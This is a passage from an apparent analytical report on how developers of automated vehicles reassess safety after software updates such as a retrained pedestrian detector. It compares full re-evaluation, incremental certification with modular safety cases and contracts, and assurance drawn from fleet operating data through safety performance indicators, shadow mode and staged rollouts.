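
A fast full evaluation relies heavily on simulation, so a mistake in the simulator can affect the evaluation of every release. Repeating the evaluation does not help if each new build is tested in a simulator with the same mistake.

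Replayed logs pose a particular problem for a retrained detector because the cameras recorded each scene from wherever the older version had driven. If the new version brakes sooner, the simulator has to generate images that no camera recorded and predict how the road worker would have reacted. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that modelling pedestrians and cyclists adds uncertainty. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that counterfactual simulation depends on the model and may not settle what would have happened. They also cite other researchers who call for a firmer statistical basis for judging when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how faithful the simulation is.

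More detailed simulation is only a partial solution. Nouri and colleagues point out that each run takes more resources as precision increases, and that full coverage becomes impractical for a system this complex. Kodiak AI concedes that engineers can simulate only the variables they have already thought of.

Developers respond by checking the simulator against real vehicles. Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) reports that the company measures and minimises the differences between them, and tests hardware on benches and in the real world where simulation cannot cover it. Kodiak also searches for failures its engineers did not foresee. Its BreakPoint tool adds realistic errors to the driving software in simulation and looks for combinations that lead to a collision. According to Awan, the tool showed that the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles in a rare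 scenario. Kodiak thinks this scenario might have taken many thousands of miles to encounter on the road.

These checks are more convincing for simulated machines than for simulated people. A track test can show that the simulated brakes match the real ones, but it cannot show how a startled road worker will move. The best test of predictions about how people will behave comes after release. Waymo treats the readiness review as a forecast and monitors the fleet to see whether the vehicles perform as expected. By then the public is already sharing the road with the new build, which is a good reason to introduce it gradually.

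### Delay to safety fixes

While engineers evaluate the new detector, the fleet keeps driving with the old one. Suppose the old detector causes one more serious injury per 5 million miles than the new one would, and the fleet drives 1 million miles a week. A two-week evaluation would then result in 0.4 additional expected injuries. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. The delay is worthwhile only if the evaluation catches defects that a shorter review would have missed, and so prevents more harm than the delay causes.

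Nobody knows in advance how likely an update is to have a hidden dangerous side effect, and the likelihood differs between updates. A small correction to a warning message is unlikely to have one, but a retrained detector might. Requiring full reassessment for both will sometimes delay a useful fix for little benefit.

Developers can reduce the risk of waiting by restricting the service. Waymo has engineers on call at all hours who can stop all or part of the fleet, and a robotaxi company could route its vehicles away from construction zones until the new detector is ready. This works less well for privately owned cars. Webb and colleagues distinguish Waymo, which directly controls its vehicles, from a company that sells a product to consumers.

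### Thresholds chosen by the developer

A strict gate offers little protection if the company sets a lenient standard for passing it. Waymo acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to build the case for readiness. Favarò and colleagues leave numerical targets out of their 2025 paper, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo has described in other publications how it sets some targets. Favarò and colleagues also caution that meeting the twelve criteria is not enough alone to show that risk is acceptable.

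Setting the targets in advance guards against one kind of abuse, but the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. An outsider can see what kinds of evidence the board considers but cannot tell whether a particular build passed comfortably or narrowly.

Existing regulations leave developers considerable room for interpretation. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that their terminology is consistent but leaves unclear how to address anything beyond net accident statistics. Two developers could therefore reassess the whole vehicle at every release and still reach different decisions about the same evidence.

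## The case for reassessing only what a change affects

A robotaxi company with one or two vehicle platforms can run the same full evaluation on every build. A large carmaker sells many models with different sensors and options, and the same software may run in most of them. In *Safe Continuous Deployment (CD) in the Automotive Industry*, Sivencrona (2025) calls exhaustive testing across all vehicle models unmanageable because features, software variants and configurations multiply too quickly.

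Incremental certification is meant to avoid reassessing the whole system for every update. The team assesses only the changed and affected parts of a new version and reuses the rest of the earlier approval. Supporters still want a complete safety case for each release, but the parts that remain sound can be carried over unchanged. SAFER's *TADDO 2*, which describes a Swedish research project on DevOps for automated vehicles, states the goal of releasing updates in many small steps, each with a complete and convincing safety case before deployment.

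Reviewers also have limited attention. If they must reread a whole safety case every two weeks, they may skim the few pages that changed. For the road-worker update, a supporter of incremental certification would rather they spend their time on the construction-zone images and new test results than on an unchanged brake analysis.

### Modules and contracts

How much of a safety case a team can reuse depends on how it built the argument. A modular safety case divides the argument into modules that correspond to parts of the product. The detector's module contains the evidence about the detector's data, training and tests, along with a few claims for use in the rest of the case. The planner's module relies on those claims without citing the detector's test results. If the test results change but the claims still hold, the planner's module can stay as it is.

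A safety contract states such claims precisely by specifying what a component guarantees if stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. ISO 26262 already allows this kind of arrangement, called a safety element out of context. A supplier develops a component, such as an operating system, without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier assumes what requirements the car will place on the component and produces safety evidence for those requirements. The carmaker then has to show that the assumptions match its vehicle. Sivencrona treats the supplier's evidence as a fragment of the vehicle's safety case and expects the carmaker to check the match at every release.

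A contract for the pedestrian detector might read as follows (all the figures are invented).

- Assumptions: the vehicle travels at no more than 50 km/h, it is daylight, and nothing hides the pedestrian from the camera.
- Guarantee: the detector reports a pedestrian in the vehicle's path from at least 40 metres away, and takes at most 0.2 seconds to process an image.

The vehicle-level argument that the vehicle can stop in time depends on these limits. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers 13.9 metres per second. If the detector takes 0.2 seconds and the planner and brakes take another 0.3, the vehicle travels about 7 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road takes another 13.9² / (2 × 5), or about 19 metres. The total is about 26 metres, well within the 40 metres at which the detector reports the pedestrian.

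Suppose the old detector reported pedestrians from 42 metres and took 0.12 seconds, while the retrained one reports them from 45 metres and takes 0.15 seconds. All the test evidence in the detector's module is new. But the stopping calculation used limits of 40 metres and 0.2 seconds, and the retrained detector meets both, so the vehicle-level argument does not need to change.

A detector that took 0.3 seconds would break the contract, although the vehicle would travel only 1.4 metres further and would still stop in time. The team must respond to a breach by reopening the timing argument, agreeing on a new limit and checking every other module that relied on the old one, even though the breach does not prove that the vehicle is unsafe.

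The contract also shows a gap in the safety case. Road workers often stand half hidden behind barriers, where one of the contract's assumptions fails, so it doesn't guarantee the detector's performance there. The team needs another reason to believe the vehicle is safe in those places, such as a rule that it slows down beside barriers.

No detector finds every pedestrian, so a usable contract has to state how often it may miss one. The contract also has to limit false alarms, or a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would satisfy it. The German project AutoDevSafeOps, which ran for three years from October 2022, worked on contracts of this kind. Its final report, Klöss, Bohara and colleagues (2025), in *MANNHEIM*, lists a publication on probabilistic contracts and describes formal safety contracts that include the ODD explicitly. A tool can then compare an assumption such as "daylight"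 with the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Whether a retrained network stays within the limits of such a contract is a separate dispute.

Sivencrona wants contracts to follow the structure of the product in four dimensions: abstraction, aggregation, allocation and functional relation. Roughly, these cover how a vehicle-level goal becomes detailed requirements, how parts make up a whole, which part must meet which requirement and which functions depend on one another. He also recommends separating complexity from criticality. For example, a developer might put a small, simple emergency brake beside a large learned planner. Engineers could then change the planner often while the most critical claims depended on the brake.

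### Safety work in every iteration

Contracts limit how far a change spreads, but someone still has to keep the safety analysis up to date. Vöst and Wagner (2016), in *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe*, proposed storing the analysis in the same versioned repository as the source code. Each item on a developer's task list would name the safety requirements it affects. A developer who changed the behaviour of a safety-relevant part would have to update the analysis before merging the code into the main version. Tools would generate tests from the analysis and run them on every build, and a failed test would block the build.

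Suppose the analysis of the road-worker problem identifies a new unsafe command, such as releasing the brakes when a worker steps behind a barrier. Under this scheme, a tool would turn the finding into a test that every later build would have to pass, including builds by engineers who had never heard of the problem.

Vöst (BMW) and Wagner (University of Stuttgart) saw risks in their own idea. Developers may lack the training to judge how a change affects safety, or may guess. Managers may trust the automatic checks so much that they give up the full analysis. Vöst and Wagner therefore kept dedicated safety engineers in the process to look after the system as a whole, and warned that nothing can replace a full re-evaluation at certain intervals. They had not yet built or tested the process.

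In *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases*, Borg, Blom and colleagues (2019) applied the same thinking to the safety argument. They proposed a work process that combines component-based design, contracts, modular assurance cases and continuous assessment. The team updates the case in each iteration, and assessors review it as it grows. The process was intended for product lines, in which many variants share components. One detector module could then serve several car models if the team checked its assumptions for each.

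The Swedish project SALIENCE4CAV continued this work from 2021 to 2023. The research institute RISE coordinated it, and the partners included the driving-software company Zenseact and the mining-equipment maker Epiroc. RISE's publication about the project, *SALIENCE4CAV*, starts from the requirement that the safety argument be complete and consistent for each update. The partners expected developers to launch an automated function for a few limited uses and then extend it through updates.

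The project produced 15 publications. Some deal with precautionary driving and with safe ways to stop when a vehicle cannot continue. Others propose out-of-distribution detection, which recognises inputs unlike the training data, as a safety mechanism for learned components. It could also warn that a contract's assumptions no longer hold. The partners also worked on safety contracts for agile development. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the project, reports in its summary *SALIENCE4CAV* that the partners developed the methods mainly in theory, with simulations in some cases, and validated them through peer review and comments from industry. This is reasonable support for the logic of the methods, but it does not show how much time the methods would save.

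### Zeller's pipeline

Software cannot reliably follow a dependency recorded only in prose. In *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps*, Zeller (2021), who works at Siemens, therefore replaces text documents with linked models. Zeller's six-stage pipeline starts after engineers have carried out the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) by hand and derived safety requirements from it.

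1. Design: engineers model the hardware, the software and their interactions, and assign the safety requirements to components.
2. Safety analysis: tools derive fault trees from the design models.
3. Implementation: engineers build the system, and can generate the software from its models.
4. Testing: tools run the usual software tests, plus tests generated from the fault trees.
5. Safety argument: tools attach the new evidence to the claims it supports.
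6. Assessment: tools generate the documents that an independent assessor needs.

The second stage uses component fault trees. An ordinary fault tree covers the whole system, while a component fault tree gives each component its own small tree, with ports through which failures enter and leave. For example, a dirty lens might enter the camera detector's tree as a failure, and "pedestrian missing" might leave it. An OR gate joins the dirty lens and the network's own errors to that output, because the detector misses the pedestrian if the lens is dirty or the network fails to detect the pedestrian. Tools then join the components' ports according to the system's architecture. When an engineer changes the design, the tools can rebuild the combined tree and repeat the analysis.

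The vehicle with three sensors from the start of this account illustrates the benefit. It brakes when at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, and the sensors' estimated probabilities of a miss are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Suppose the camera is the worst of the three, and its retrained detector misses nobody in 1,000 new encounters. The camera's estimated probability of a miss then falls from 3/1002 to 1/1002. An engineer changes only that number, and the tool recalculates the probability that at least two sensors miss together, which falls from about 1.1 to about 0.5 in 100,000. The trees for the lidar and the radar don't change.

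The fault trees also help with fault-injection testing, in which engineers cause a failure on purpose to check that the safety mechanisms cope with it. If the combined tree shows that the vehicle should tolerate one missing camera detection, a tool can generate a test that deletes the detection and checks that the vehicle still brakes. The tool uses data probes, small pieces of software that monitor and alter values inside the running system without other side effects. The test can run in simulation or on the real control unit.

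Zeller uses a machine-readable package called a Digital Dependability Identity for the safety argument, linking its claims to the hazard analysis, architecture, safety analyses and evidence. Engineers write the basic claims by hand and revise them only when requirements change. Tools add the evidence from each run and check that the case is complete and consistent. Zeller also wants the assessor to follow the project throughout, instead of certifying everything at once before release.

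Because the HARA is manual, the pipeline helps less with a large update. If the new detector is meant to let the vehicle drive through construction zones it used to avoid, the pipeline has to wait while engineers spend weeks or months analyzing the new hazards. Zeller suggests that detailed simulation of a system and its surroundings could help identify hazards and rate their risk, and cites an example from manufacturing. He also leaves automated change impact analysis, tool qualification and the extension to machine learning for future work.

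That last extension is a large one. Zeller's tools derive fault trees for software from state diagrams, function charts or Simulink models, which all describe behaviour in steps that a tool can analyse. A trained network has no such description, so an engineer would probably have to write the detector's failure modes by hand. Zeller built the pipeline from existing methods and did not test it as a whole on a product.

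### A query for the evidence that a change invalidates

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes a method specifically for learned components. Engineers add semantic tags to the safety argument to identify what each part is about. They also express each piece of evidence as a measured quantity or a logical formula, so that a computer can check whether it still holds. After a change, a query over the argument identifies the evidence that is no longer valid.

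A small invented argument for the pedestrian detector has two claims (G1 and G2) and three pieces of evidence (E1 to E3).

| Node | Content | Tags | Holds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The vehicle stops for pedestrians in its path | Vehicle | G2 and E3 hold |
| G2 | The detector finds pedestrians in time | Detector | E1 and E2 hold |
| E1 | Detection tests at 40 metres | Model weights, test images | The detector finds at least 99% of all pedestrians and 99% of road workers |
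| E2 | Coverage of the training data | Training images | Every listed condition has at least 500 images |
| E3 | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Brakes, tyres | The distance is at most 30 metres |

The engineers add images from construction zones and retrain the model, so the set of changed items is Δ = {training images, model weights}. The query returns every piece of evidence E for which tags(E) ∩ Δ is not empty, that is, every piece with at least one tag in Δ. Here it returns E1 and E2. The tool then moves up the argument and marks G2, which depends on them, and G1, which depends on G2. It does not mark E3, because neither the brakes nor the tyres have changed.

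Next the tool evaluates the two conditions. E2 holds because every category in the training data has more than 500 images. E1 fails because the new model finds 99.4 per cent of road workers in the detection tests but only 98.7 per cent of all pedestrians. The retraining has fixed one weakness but created another, so G2 and G1 are no longer supported and the team cannot release the model. After another round of training, the figures are 99.3 and 99.1 per cent. All the conditions now hold, and nobody has had to repeat the braking tests.

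When people write the conditions, they decide whether 99 per cent is a sensible threshold and whether the test images include enough crouching workers. The query cannot check either decision. The method's example was a camera-based emergency brake on a vehicle in a factory, where the surroundings vary much less than on a public road.

Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, present a semi-automated, partly quantitative method that starts from a change in the inputs the model may encounter. It works out how the change affects other safety documents, including the datasets and performance requirements, and recommends what engineers should do. For example, if a developer adds construction zones to the ODD, a previously sufficient dataset may now have too few images of barriers. The researchers built the method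 into a safety engineering tool called FASTEN and demonstrated it on a learned pedestrian detector for an ADS.

This is closer to the road-worker update than most of the research, and it addresses a gap in earlier work. The 2021 review by Cârlan and colleagues covered 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases and found none that dealt with a change in assumptions about the operating environment. Engineers had to check by hand every argument that relied on such an assumption. However, the 2022 method is narrower than a full impact analysis because it deals only with arguments that the training and test data are sufficient. A claim about stopping distance, for example, would need another method.

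### The trial on automated valet parking

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of automatic assurance case maintenance on an industrial automated parking system. The driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the system plans a path to a free space and parks. A learned object detector triggers an emergency brake when it recognises an obstacle within a set distance. The main safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless the car is standing still.

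The Evidential Tool Bus is a framework that connects separate engineering tools and runs them in the order an argument requires. The researchers, from the institute fortiss and the supplier DENSO, drew an argument pattern that divides the top-level goal into three parts: the requirements are valid, each component is safe, and the system as a whole is safe. They then wrote the pattern as rules in Datalog, a logic language in which a conclusion follows once all its listed conditions hold. One rule about the whole system calls OpenSBT, a tool that searches in simulation for scenarios where the car behaves dangerously. The framework stores the results as evidence and, if a step fails, reports which one.

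The framework can also run across several organisations. A supplier could keep its tools on its own computers and contribute the resulting evidence to the carmaker's safety case. This is useful because the company that retrains a detector may not be the one that builds the car.

To test maintenance, the researchers changed the requirements. The framework identified four goals that the change affected directly, including the checks on the requirements themselves. It always repeats the work on directly affected goals. It also identified five goals that the change could affect only through other goals, among them the safety of the detector, the planner and the controller. It repeats the work on those five only if the first four produce different results. For instance, if engineers reword a requirement but the formal specification stays the same, the detector's tests need not run again.

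This rule avoids much unnecessary work, but the trial was limited. Sorokin and colleagues wrote and validated the Datalog rules by hand. They did not try to build a complete assurance case, which they expect would need many more goals. They also did not establish how confident anyone could be in the individual claims, for example that OpenSBT had found every dangerous scenario. They mention retraining the detector as a reason for the work, but the change they traced was to a requirement. A retrained detector would presumably trigger the system-level simulation as well, because those tests take the whole parking system as their input. Even an incremental method may therefore repeat some of the most demanding tests after each retraining.

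### Projects since 2024

TADDO2 is the largest current Swedish effort on the subject. It has about 15 million Swedish kronor in funding and runs from June 2024 to May 2027, according to Vinnova's *Trustworthy Automated Driving DevOps TADDO2*. Its partners include Scania, the self-driving truck company Einride and the supplier Magna. In their position paper for the project, Cassel and colleagues call for a single information model that describes the vehicle's functions, safety properties, requirements and solutions in a formal language, from the whole ADS down to its hardware and software. They argue that with such a model, engineers would always know the impact of a change and could limit verification and validation to the affected components.

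Cassel and colleagues estimate that just adding today's DevOps methods to traditional safety methods would leave lead times of many months at best, and years at worst. Other engineers have estimated a much shorter time, two weeks, for a bug fix, perhaps because Cassel and colleagues have new functionality in mind. Cassel and colleagues give no measurements, and they were arguing for a research programme.

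A follow-up project led by Volvo Cars began in 2026. KTH, the technical university that coordinates the science, describes plans in *VerSACE* for contract-based structures that include learned functions. The partners also want to trace how a change, such as a new sensor, affects the architecture, data models, test cases and assurance case. To look for false development assumptions, they plan to use automated tests that learn how the system behaves and search for failures.

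Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* describes a framework, from a completed German project of the same name, for updating a driving function over the air together with its safety processes. The partners produced more than 80 methods and tools, and Klöss and colleagues write that four industrial use cases showed greater efficiency and faster delivery of safe updates. The partners are assessing their own work, but their assessment is based on more industrial trials than most work in the field.

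The newest project, Mod2SDV, was still at its launch stage on 2 December 2026. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) reports that the partners want to determine automatically which safety evidence remains valid after a change and which needs renewing, then derive virtual tests for the affected parts. Jan Reich, who leads the institute's safety engineering department and previously worked with Zeller on Digital Dependability Identities, argues that developers should not have to redo the entire safety verification for every update. Zeller left automated change impact analysis to future work in 2021, and it was still a research goal in 2026.

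### Missing links

A query can follow only the links that someone has recorded. In the five-node argument, E3 has the tags "brakes" and "tyres", but stopping distance also depends on how quickly the detector reports a pedestrian. If the retrained network takes half a second longer, the vehicle travels another 7 metres before it brakes, and the stopping distance rises from 26 to 33 metres, above the limit of 30. The query does not return E3 because nobody tagged it "model weights", so the old result stays in the safety case.

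Supporters reply that the team would have caught this error by checking the new model against a contract that limited the detector's processing time to 0.2 seconds. They add that tools can look for gaps before a change goes through. In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues developed automated checks for inconsistencies between the safety case and other safety documents, and Sivencrona wants changes to meet extra conditions before they join the main software. Such checks can detect a missing document or a broken link, but they are less likely to detect a dependency that nobody thought of.

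Engineers can err on the side of caution by having the tool mark anything that might be affected. The 2021 review found that all but a few existing tools already marked more of the safety case than a change had invalidated. If a tool marks nearly everything after each retraining, the team is back to a full reassessment. Failure to mark affected parts has had less attention. Fifteen of the 26 approaches identified only the directly affected parts and did not follow the effects further through the argument. The reviewers judged accuracy by the absence of false alarms, and none of their six criteria measured how often a tool missed an affected part.

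Even rare mistakes in impact analysis add up when releases are frequent. If an analysis misses an affected claim in 1 update out of 100, independently each time, the probability of at least one miss in a year of weekly updates is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent. Later updates may then rely on the outdated evidence. The periodic full re-evaluation that Vöst and Wagner recommended would limit how long such an error could last. A team that did a full re-evaluation every three months could still use incremental assessment for the dozen or so weekly releases in between.

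### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Two components can affect each other without exchanging any data. If the detector and the planner share a processor, a larger detector may leave the planner less computing time and make it react late. No contract about the detector's output would reveal this. Sivencrona raises the problem for Linux, which carmakers increasingly want to use. The standard version does not strictly separate applications unless engineers set up containers or similar barriers, and its timing can vary. Whether a component can meet a contract that requires an answer within 0.2 seconds therefore depends on what else is running.

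Engineers can reduce such interference by giving each component a reserved share of the processor and stating that share in its contract. Effects that arise through traffic are harder to deal with. The detector's contract sets a minimum distance for reporting a pedestrian but no maximum, so it allows a model that recognises road workers from much further away and makes the vehicle brake earlier than the driver behind expects. The team could add a limit on how sharply the planner brakes for a distant pedestrian, but someone would first have to identify the problem.

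This is the main reason to keep some tests of the complete vehicle even when the impact analysis finds no need for them. Incremental certification allows such tests. A developer could run a fixed set of them on every build and use the impact analysis to decide which documents, analyses and component tests to renew. This would save less, but a mistake in the impact analysis would have less serious consequences.

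Retraining makes hidden dependencies more likely, because even a small change in the data can alter a model in ways nobody predicts. *Transfer Assurance* notes that current practice would therefore require a full assessment and a new safety case for the retrained model. It argues that the effort should become more proportionate to the size of the change.

### The size of the demonstrations

Researchers have tested these methods on systems much simpler than a robotaxi. The tagged evidence belonged to a factory vehicle, and the valet-parking trial used an incomplete safety case. Zeller's source for tracing changes through a Digital Dependability Identity is a study of a medical infusion pump. The safety case for the SMIRK pedestrian brake needed 34 artefacts for one learned component, even though its ODD was deliberately minimal. A full ADS has many components that interact in open traffic.

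A large safety case could make selective reassessment harder, because it has more links to record and keep correct, and more places where one may be missing. It could also make selective reassessment more worthwhile, because there is more work that a team could avoid repeating. Developers can start with parts whose boundaries are well understood, such as the brakes or the operating system, and continue to reassess the learned driving functions as a whole.

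A developer that already runs full evaluations could test the incremental method at little risk. For each update, engineers would record which parts the impact analysis marked as unaffected, then run the full evaluation anyway and check those parts for problems. If they found none in 50 comparable updates, they could be 95 per cent confident that the analysis misses a detectable problem in fewer than about 6 per cent of updates. With a release every two weeks, this would take nearly two years.

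## The case for letting data from operation carry more of the argument

Reassessment before release, whether full or selective, covers only the hazards that someone has thought of or that a test happens to reveal. Supporters of the third approach doubt that this can ever be enough on open roads. They would still require reassessment before release, but they treat the safety case as a set of predictions about the vehicle in traffic. The developer has to check these predictions against data from operation and correct the case when they are wrong.

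### Why the argument stays incomplete

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, call the number of scenarios a vehicle may meet in its lifetime "virtually infinite", before counting variations in weather and lighting. Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge, in *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems*, separate known unknowns from unknown unknowns. More testing will measure a known unknown, such as a sensor's miss rate, more precisely, but it helps with an unknown unknown, such as a hazard that nobody has listed, only if the hazard happens to occur during testing.

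BMW's team expects such gaps even after its statistical work for the traffic-jam system. Werling and colleagues write that developers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, that real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and that hazards may become more or less frequent over time, possibly because of the automated vehicles themselves. For example, contractors might learn that robotaxis always stop for a high-visibility vest and start hanging vests on barriers.

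Some known scenarios are also too rare to test directly. In one of BMW's examples, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. This happens about once in 50 hours of operation, and the system is allowed to fail in at most 1 of 2 million encounters. Demonstrating that directly would take about 2 million trials without a failure, or 100 million hours on the road. BMW's solution was to use redundant sensors and test them separately. But 100,000 customers' cars, each using the system for 400 hours a year, would encounter the scenario 2 million times in two and a half years. Engineers would probably have changed the software several times by then, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) points out that after a change it is less certain that earlier operating evidence is still relevant.

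### Assurance earned in use

In *SafeOps*, Fayollas, Flebus and Bonnin (2020) propose linking certification to operation. A system would meet a first level of safety assurance on delivery and reach higher levels once data from use had validated it. For example, a robotaxi company might deliver its road-worker detector with enough evidence for its cars to pass construction zones slowly. It could then apply for a higher level for the same software once the fleet's records confirmed the predicted miss rate.

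Johansson and Koopman (2022), in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, want to apply the same kind of learning to the standards. They think the link between the practices that standards require and the resulting safety is too weak, and that developers might be able to drop some practices and might need to add others. They propose that developers trace a path from the safety case to engineering practices to outcomes on the road, and that future editions of ISO 26262 include this feedback. Their proposal requires the first deployment to be safe already.

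### Safety performance indicators

Engineers need to link feedback to specific claims in the safety case, or they will collect a great deal of data without knowing which claims it bears on. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to make this link. Philip Koopman, who wrote the original proposal for the standard, and Aaron Kane define SPIs more strictly in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Under their definition, an SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case, and the claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold.

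An SPI for the retrained detector might look like this (the figures are invented).

- Claim: in construction zones, the detector reports at least 99 per cent of road workers in the vehicle's path from 40 metres or more.
- Metric: the share of workers it reported later than that, or never, in the last 5,000 encounters.
- Threshold: 1 per cent.
- Source of data: fleet logs. The vehicle usually gets closer and its lidar eventually picks up the worker, so engineers can go back and check when the camera's detector should have reported them.

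If the logs contain 80 late or missing detections, the rate is 1.6 per cent and the claim is false. But the claim could still be false when the rate is acceptable, because the count omits any worker whom no sensor picked up.

A miss rate counts as a safety performance indicator (SPI) only if it has a threshold, because whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives. Smoothness in corners counts only if a safety claim depends on it.

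Some SPIs make sense only for a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If a fleet's true rate were exactly on budget, the probability of at least one incident in 50 million kilometres would be 39 per cent, so a single incident proves little. The probability of three or more would be only about 1.4 per cent, so three would suggest that the fleet is over budget.

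Incidents are lagging indicators, which record harm or failure after the fact. Late detections are a leading indicator, because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

### What a breach obliges the developer to do

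Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work at Volkswagen companies, turned the standard's requirements into an explicit argument. After a breach, the developer has to find the root cause and respond in three areas: operations, the system and the safety case.

Suppose the 80 late detections mostly involve one contractor, whose crews wear dark green. The company can immediately slow its vehicles near construction zones, route them elsewhere or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. Engineers then add images of dark clothing to the training data and retrain the detector. They also correct the safety case, which had assumed bright vests, and consider whether they could have had an earlier warning.

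The retrained detector is an update. UL 4600 requires engineers to consider the safety performance indicators in the impact analysis for each software update, and to record which version each measurement came from. Otherwise, engineers could count the old detector's clean record as evidence for its replacement.

Loba and colleagues allow a milder response. They expect many breaches early in commercial service, some of them only because engineers set a threshold badly. In their example, an automated truck must not drive in heavy snow, and an SPI tracks how often it fails to recognise snowfall. After a breach, engineers might recalibrate the threshold, or they might find that the truck needs different sensors or a smaller ODD. Recalibration is reasonable when the original figure was a guess, but it also gives a company an easy way to dismiss a breach, so someone outside the team that missed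 the target should probably have to approve it.

It is less clear how much one breach should lower confidence in a claim that much other evidence supports. Herd and Heinemann (2026) studied this in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, using a detector for construction cones. In tests before operation, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7 per cent. In simulated driving, a monitor checked ten camera frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the detector missed at least half the cones within a set distance.

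With r good frames and s violations, the method assigns r/(r + s + 2) to belief in the SPI, s/(r + s + 2) to disbelief and 2/(r + s + 2) to uncertainty. Seven good frames and three violations give 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. If engineers simply added these ten results to the earlier 2,440, the success rate would fall only to 95.6 per cent, and the violations would be easy to miss. The method therefore combines the new evidence with the old and then, as a separate penalty, moves some belief in the claim to disbelief. In the simulation, confidence dropped immediately after a violation and recovered slowly.

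That is sensible for an alarm, but the result is no longer a straightforward estimate of how often the detector fails. The simulator also had the position of every cone, which a real vehicle does not. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, take a different approach, using the example of an aircraft that taxis autonomously. A breached indicator shows which claim is false but not how much more dangerous the system has become, so they connect the measurements to a model of operational risk and recalculate the risk.

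### From shadow mode to the whole fleet

Some ways of collecting operating data expose the public to much more risk than others. In shadow mode, new software runs in a vehicle on live sensor data without controlling the vehicle. The vehicle acts on the old detector's output while the new detector processes the same images, and engineers examine the scenes where the two disagree. This shows how well the new model performs on current roads, how often it raises false alarms and how long it takes to run on the real processor. Shadow mode adds almost no risk, provided it does not slow down the software that controls the vehicle. However, if both detectors miss the same worker, comparing them will not reveal the error.

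Shadow mode also cannot show how other people would have reacted to the new software's driving. If the new software had been driving and had braked at 5 m/s², after two seconds the vehicle would have been 10 metres further back and travelling 36 km/h slower. As with replayed logs, the images would no longer match those the new software would have received, and the driver behind did not have to respond to any braking. Shadow mode therefore provides much better evidence about a detector than about a planner.

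A staged rollout fills part of that gap by installing the new version in a few vehicles first. Engineers can compare them with the rest of the fleet on the same streets in the same week, and other road users' reactions are real. Suppose a fleet drives 1 million miles a week and 1 per cent of it gets the update. If hard braking normally happens once per 100 miles, the updated vehicles will produce about 100 cases in the first week, enough to reveal a large increase. A type of crash that happens once per million miles would take about two years to appear. How easily the company can undo the release also matters. A robotaxi operator can recall a few vehicles to the depot, but Sivencrona warns that carmakers cannot roll back software at scale while customers are on the motorway.

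If the developer restricts the ODD, every vehicle may get the update but use it only in easier conditions, such as construction zones in daylight at low speed. The developer then learns how well the vehicle performs in those conditions, but very little about the conditions it excluded. A fleet that avoids construction zones at night will not collect the images it needs to drive in them, unless the company sends vehicles there with human drivers and runs the software in shadow mode.

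The vehicle also has to notice when it leaves the ODD, which Loba and colleagues consider inevitable on open roads. It must then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. Loba and colleagues suggest an SPI for how often these manoeuvres succeed. A team at BMW works around the clock to analyse every such manoeuvre in customers' cars. If unexpected incidents cluster on one stretch of road, BMW uses set criteria to decide when to shut the system down there.

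Runtime monitors across the fleet check during each journey that a component behaves as assumed in the safety case. In AutoDevSafeOps, Fraunhofer IKS used monitors to check safety contracts and trigger a response when a component deviated, both in a digital twin and in a real vehicle. A monitor can directly measure whether the detector responds within 0.2 seconds, but detecting that it has missed a person requires information from another source, such as the lidar.

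*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) presents a monitor for unreliable perception and uses its results in a safety case. The paper makes the conservative assumption that every hazardous perception error leads to a crash, but a human safety expert must still review the resulting bound and decide whether the case is valid. A monitor may use the same data as an SPI, but it may stop a single vehicle immediately, while an SPI might reveal a problem only when engineers review past data from the whole fleet.

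Out-of-distribution detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs, is another kind of monitor. *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) proposes that a system should recognise when it may have met an unknown hazard, react at once and start a redesign. Such monitors come closest to addressing unknown unknowns, but they detect unfamiliarity rather than danger. A monitor may flag a strangely painted lorry that the vehicle handles well, and flag nothing when the vehicle misses a road worker in an ordinary scene.

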